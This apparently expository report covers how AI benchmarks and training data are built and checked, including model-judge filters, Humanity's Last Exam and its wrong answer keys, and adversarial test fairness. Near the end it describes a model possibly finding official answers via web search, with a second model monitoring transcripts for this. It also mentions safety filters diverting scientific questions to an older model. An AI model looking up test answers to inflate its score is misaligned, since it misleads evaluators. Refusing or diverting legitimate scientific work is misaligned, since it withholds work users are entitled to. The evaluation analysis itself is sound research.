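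Klein used two language models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, to filter 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. In 89 of the pairs, most of the workers had judged that the edit failed to change the intended opinion. A pair passed the filter only if both models classified the intended opinion as changed and the other as unchanged, and neither model detected a loss of fluency or a large change in meaning elsewhere in the text.

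The filter rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the good ones. It accepted about 220 of the 440 good edits and 14 of the 89 failures, which raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%. Some of the rejected edits may have had faults that the workers' labels did not cover, such as clumsy wording.

Of the two judges, gpt-oss-120b was about as good as a person at deciding whether an opinion was the same in both texts. It agreed with the majority of workers in 92% of pairs, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other four in 90% to 91%. Qwen3-32B agreed less often, in 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that people had not noticed or did not count. Requiring both judges to approve made the filter strict.

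Klein also planted errors in machine-written edits that the judges had already accepted, and the two judges together caught gross errors much better than subtle ones. In product reviews, at most 8% of reversed opinions and 10% of garbled texts passed both judges. Changes in the strength of an opinion passed both in 16% to 18% of cases, and gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of them. A newer and stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then read 100 accepted product-review edits. They rated as wrong 12% to 22% of the edits that added or removed a negation, and they agreed with each other on 73% of all 100 edits.

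### What is left for people

People now mostly check text instead of writing it, and how much they have to check depends on the generator. The next table estimates the cost for ChatGPT's two failure rates in Sen and colleagues' study. It assumes that two people check each edit at 15 cents apiece and catch every failure, and that Klein's filter works as well on these texts as it did on restaurant reviews.

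| For every 100 machine edits | 14% fail | 42% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits, people check everything | 86 | 58 |
| Checking cost per good edit | 35 cents | 52 cents |
| Good edits after the model judges | 43 | 29 |
| Failures that the judges miss | 2 | 7 |
| Checking cost per good edit, people check what is left | 32 cents | 37 cents |
| Share correct if nobody checks what is left | 95% | 81% |

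All of these costs are well below that of a crowd worker's edit, which was about a dollar. Using the judges saves little when the generator is reliable. It saves more when the generator fails often, but nearly a fifth of the labels would then be wrong without a human check afterwards. A model can replace good edits that the judges reject for almost nothing, but the judges may reject subtle edits most often, which would leave an easier dataset.

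Someone also has to decide what the labels mean and which features the edits should vary. For example, the claim that men are less willing than women to take risks counts as a failed edit only because the researchers had a definition of sexism to apply. The generators in these studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The leading models would probably fail less often and need less checking, but someone would still have to define the labels.

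### Crowd workers who use models

Paying crowd workers to write text no longer guarantees that a human wrote it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% did. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

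The 44% is the share of researchers who had met the problem, not the share of texts affected. It may be too high, because these researchers may have been more likely to take part, or too low, because others may have missed the problem in their own data. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of the workers. A 2023 study estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used them for open-ended questions.

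Researchers mostly recognise answers that workers generated with a language model by their style or by how quickly they arrive, but neither sign is reliable. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without treating them differently. Some had tried to prevent them by warning workers or disabling copy and paste, but a determined worker can get around either measure. Supervised or in-house writing gives researchers more control but costs more.

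In adversarial collection, workers who earn a bonus for every model error have a further reason to let a language model write their attempts. The edits from Kaushik and colleagues and the hypotheses in ANLI date from 2019, before such tools were widely available, so they can still serve as samples of human writing. Researchers who collect new human edits to compare with machine edits would first have to establish that people wrote them.

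## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions kept because models failed

By 2024, language models could write most of what researchers used to buy from crowd workers, but specialists could still ask questions the models couldn't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected 2,500 such questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They accepted a question only if models had failed it, as with the test sets of Adversarial NLI (ANLI).

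The exam is for testing models, not training them. Its makers wanted a test on which leading models still had room to improve. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, those models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Each question went through up to five steps:

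1. A specialist wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and an explanation. One question asks, "In Greek mythology, who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather?"
2. Several leading models tried to answer it, among them GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model succeeded, the system rejected the question. Multiple-choice questions could survive one correct answer, because a model may guess.
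3. Other specialists reviewed the questions that the models had failed, and the organisers chose among those that passed.
4. The organisers published the exam and paid members of the public to report errors, until March 2025.
5. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes this last step, after which questions from a reserve filled some of the gaps.

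The prize fund was $500,000. The table divides it by the number of questions at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Prize money per item |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | Over 70,000 | About $7 |
| Questions that the models failed | About 13,000 | About $38 |
| Questions in the public exam | 2,500 | $200 |

At $200, a question cost more than 250 times as much as one in *Beat the AI*. This figure is slightly too high in one respect, because the prizes also helped pay for a private set of questions that the organisers hold back to detect overfitting. But it leaves out nearly all of the labour. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, so at least 1,950 of the final questions earned their writers no money, though contributors could become co-authors of the paper.

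There were 28 attempts for every question in the exam. If an attempt took half an hour, which is a guess, each final question took 14 hours of specialists' time. At $40 an hour that would be $560, not counting review, and many professors and doctors would charge more.

### What selection does to the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, as it does for other adversarial questions. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, so the question is more likely to be kept.

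Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones. All 50 faulty questions survive, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. About a third of the survivors (50 of 145) then have wrong keys, although the specialists were right 95% of the time. In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve,

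share of survivors with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The result gets worse as models improve. The next table keeps e at 5%.

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

Models failed to answer the question in about 19% of attempts for Humanity's Last Exam, and only those attempts passed the filter. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by about 5.4, so an initial 5% would have become 27%. This is only a rough estimate, because writers could revise a question and try again, and nobody knows the initial share.

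Reviewers can remove some of the questions with wrong answer keys. In the example with 145 survivors, reviewers who caught half of these questions and kept all the sound ones would lower the share of wrong keys from 34% to 21%. ANLI's checkers, who confirmed only about half of the models' apparent errors, did this job well because judging a sentence about a short passage takes no expertise. Checking an organic chemistry question requires another chemist, possibly for an afternoon. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

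### Audits of the chemistry and biology answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own search agent and outside specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

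One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and calculations suggest that it would be a solid and too reactive to count as noble. The question passed the model screening because no model was likely to choose that answer.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Much of the difference between that 18% and FutureHouse's 30% comes from the counting rule. If one dissenting expert is enough to mark a question as disputed, the 18% rises to 25%.

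These figures are about as high as one would expect from keeping only questions that models failed, and Ríos blames that selection. But the audits can't separate its effect from that of hasty reviewing, which The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also mentions. Auditing a sample of the rejected questions as well would test this directly. If their answers were wrong far less often, the filter would be responsible. The subject may also matter, because biological rules often have exceptions that a short answer ignores, while a proof settles most mathematical questions.

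Errors in the answer key limit how well any model can score. If 15.4% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the official answers. Some of the disputed answers may be correct, so the true limit may be somewhat higher.

Two cleaned versions of the exam now exist. FutureHouse released a vetted set of biology and chemistry questions, and the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond. *AI Model Evaluations*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Images accompany 27% of them, compared with 14% in the original exam. Because the mix of questions changed too, the difference between a model's scores on the original exam and HLE-Diamond can't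 be used to estimate how many of the original answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as "legacy".

### A test of what one model could not do

Even with perfect answer keys, a test of this kind may measure the wrong thing. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure. In their view, a benchmark should represent its task, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences between systems, and discourage harmful social bias. Collecting the examples that a model fails does little to meet these criteria, and it can make the test less representative of the task by excluding everything the model already does well.

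Suppose a task has ten equally common kinds of question, and the model used to select test questions can answer nine of them. The test will contain only the tenth kind. A new model that can answer the tenth kind but no longer answers two of the others will score 100% on this test, compared with zero for the old model, even though the new model's accuracy on the whole task is 80% and the old model's was 90%.

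The same point applies to early scores on Humanity's Last Exam. About four in five of the specialists' attempts, most of which were presumably meant to defeat the models, had been screened out because models could answer them. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the remaining questions right, so its low score doesn't show near-total ignorance. Scale AI claims only that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, and says it would not by itself show an ability to do research.

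### Does the test single out some models?

RoBERTa's scores on ANLI showed how a test built from one model's failures can handicap that model and others like it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 models, mostly versions of BERT, RoBERTa and similar networks. People had written the examples in the ordinary way, and a program called AFLite then selected the hard ones for each model in turn:

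1. Take the model's internal representation of every example.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a random part of the training data.
3. Remove the test examples that most of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining data until few examples drop out.

The researchers applied this to SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. Selection with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the part that remained after selection with the strongest model.

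The ranking of the models changed too. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on examples selected with that same model, it usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model had selected the examples. Some of this is noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

People also disagreed most about the labels of the selected examples, and they disagreed more when a stronger model was used to select them. This is the same problem as the wrong answer keys, but here the votes of five annotators make it visible. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these examples were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or just difficult.

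They had less evidence on tests that people write against a live model. On ANLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, every model did worse than on ordinary data, and RoBERTa again did unusually badly on the ANLI rounds written against it. Only BERT and RoBERTa were both models that people wrote against and models that were tested, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions using models from three companies, which spreads the resulting disadvantage among them but still makes the first published scores hard to compare. OpenAI's o1 had already failed the questions, and it scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out after the questions were collected, scored 13.4%. That figure covers only the questions without images, but some of the gap between the two models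 may exist only because o1 was used in the selection and o3-mini was not.

### The case for adversarial tests, and AdvScore

Supporters of adversarial testing accept much of this criticism. In *Dynabench*, which introduced the platform of the same name, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that people who write against a model may produce unnatural text, and that nobody can collect examples against a model that doesn't exist yet. They reply that ordinary crowdsourced text is artificial too, and that using several different models and collecting new rounds should reduce the bias. Phang and colleagues also consider adversarial tests workable, but advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and never to judge a test's difficulty by the model that helped to build it. Their results give the supporters' view some support, since stronger models still tended to do better on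 the human-written adversarial sets.

This defence works best if the questions are hard for models for reasons that don't apply to people. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore to measure this. They had people and models answer the same questions, then used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each respondent's skill and each question's difficulty. A question scores well if people are much more likely than models to answer it correctly. The measure also takes into account how well a question separates skilled from unskilled respondents, and it penalises ambiguity.

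The central comparison is between human and model accuracy on each question. For example, if skilled people answered a question correctly 90% of the time and models 10% of the time, the difference would be 80 points. If both succeeded 10% of the time, the difference would be zero, and the question would merely be hard. A question with a wrong key also gets about zero, because people who know the subject are marked wrong about as often as models are. Comparing models with people therefore catches faulty questions that selecting on model failure alone would keep. It also requires a second round of human work, since people have to answer the questions as well as write them. Sung and colleagues used 9,347 human responses.

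Whether Humanity's Last Exam is adversarial depends on which people are compared with the models. Most educated adults would get almost nothing right, so by their standard it is not. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts specialists at around 90% in their own fields, which would have been 82 points ahead of o1. That figure may be too high, since it is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15.4% of the answers.

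*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, comes closer to what AdvScore rewards. People find its 544 prompts easy, and a model's failure on them is surprising. For one prompt, the model sees a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

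As with contrast consistency, part of the drop is arithmetic. Random errors alone would lower a score of 97% on single prompts to 89% on groups of four. The remaining errors are informative because 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models involved seeing something in an image. By late 2026, it had become difficult to find text that is easy for people but hard for the best models.

### How long the exam stayed hard

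Phan and colleagues predicted at the outset that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and they were close. The table shows how scores rose and the conditions of each test.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | No tools, all questions |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | No tools, text-only questions |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | No tools |
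| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Web search and code |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Tools account for some of the rise. They added 7.9 points to Mythos Preview's score, according to a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If they helped Fable 5.2 about as much, it would score around 66% without them, which is still eight times o1's score from less than two years earlier.

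A model with web search might find the official answers, which have been public since 2025. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam when it tested Mythos Preview. A second model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos had found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marked the answer wrong in confirmed cases. Neither precaution helps if a model has already seen the answers in training.

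The 55.5% in the table, from Artificial Analysis' results page for the exam, is a combined score for two models, because Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its safety filters flag them. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions from tests such as this exam.

As scores rise, disputed official answers can account for a larger share of a model's errors. Experts dispute the official answers to 15.4% of the questions. Fable 5.2 missed 25.8% of the questions, and if it missed all the disputed ones, the disputed questions would make up about 60% of its apparent errors. For o1, which missed 92%, the share would be at most 17%. A test with this many doubtful answers can therefore separate weak models from strong ones but is poorly suited to comparing the strongest.

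HLE-Diamond should do that better if its answers are more reliable, but it may not remain difficult for long. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models get one attempt per question without tools, and a language model decides whether each answer matches the official one. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way.
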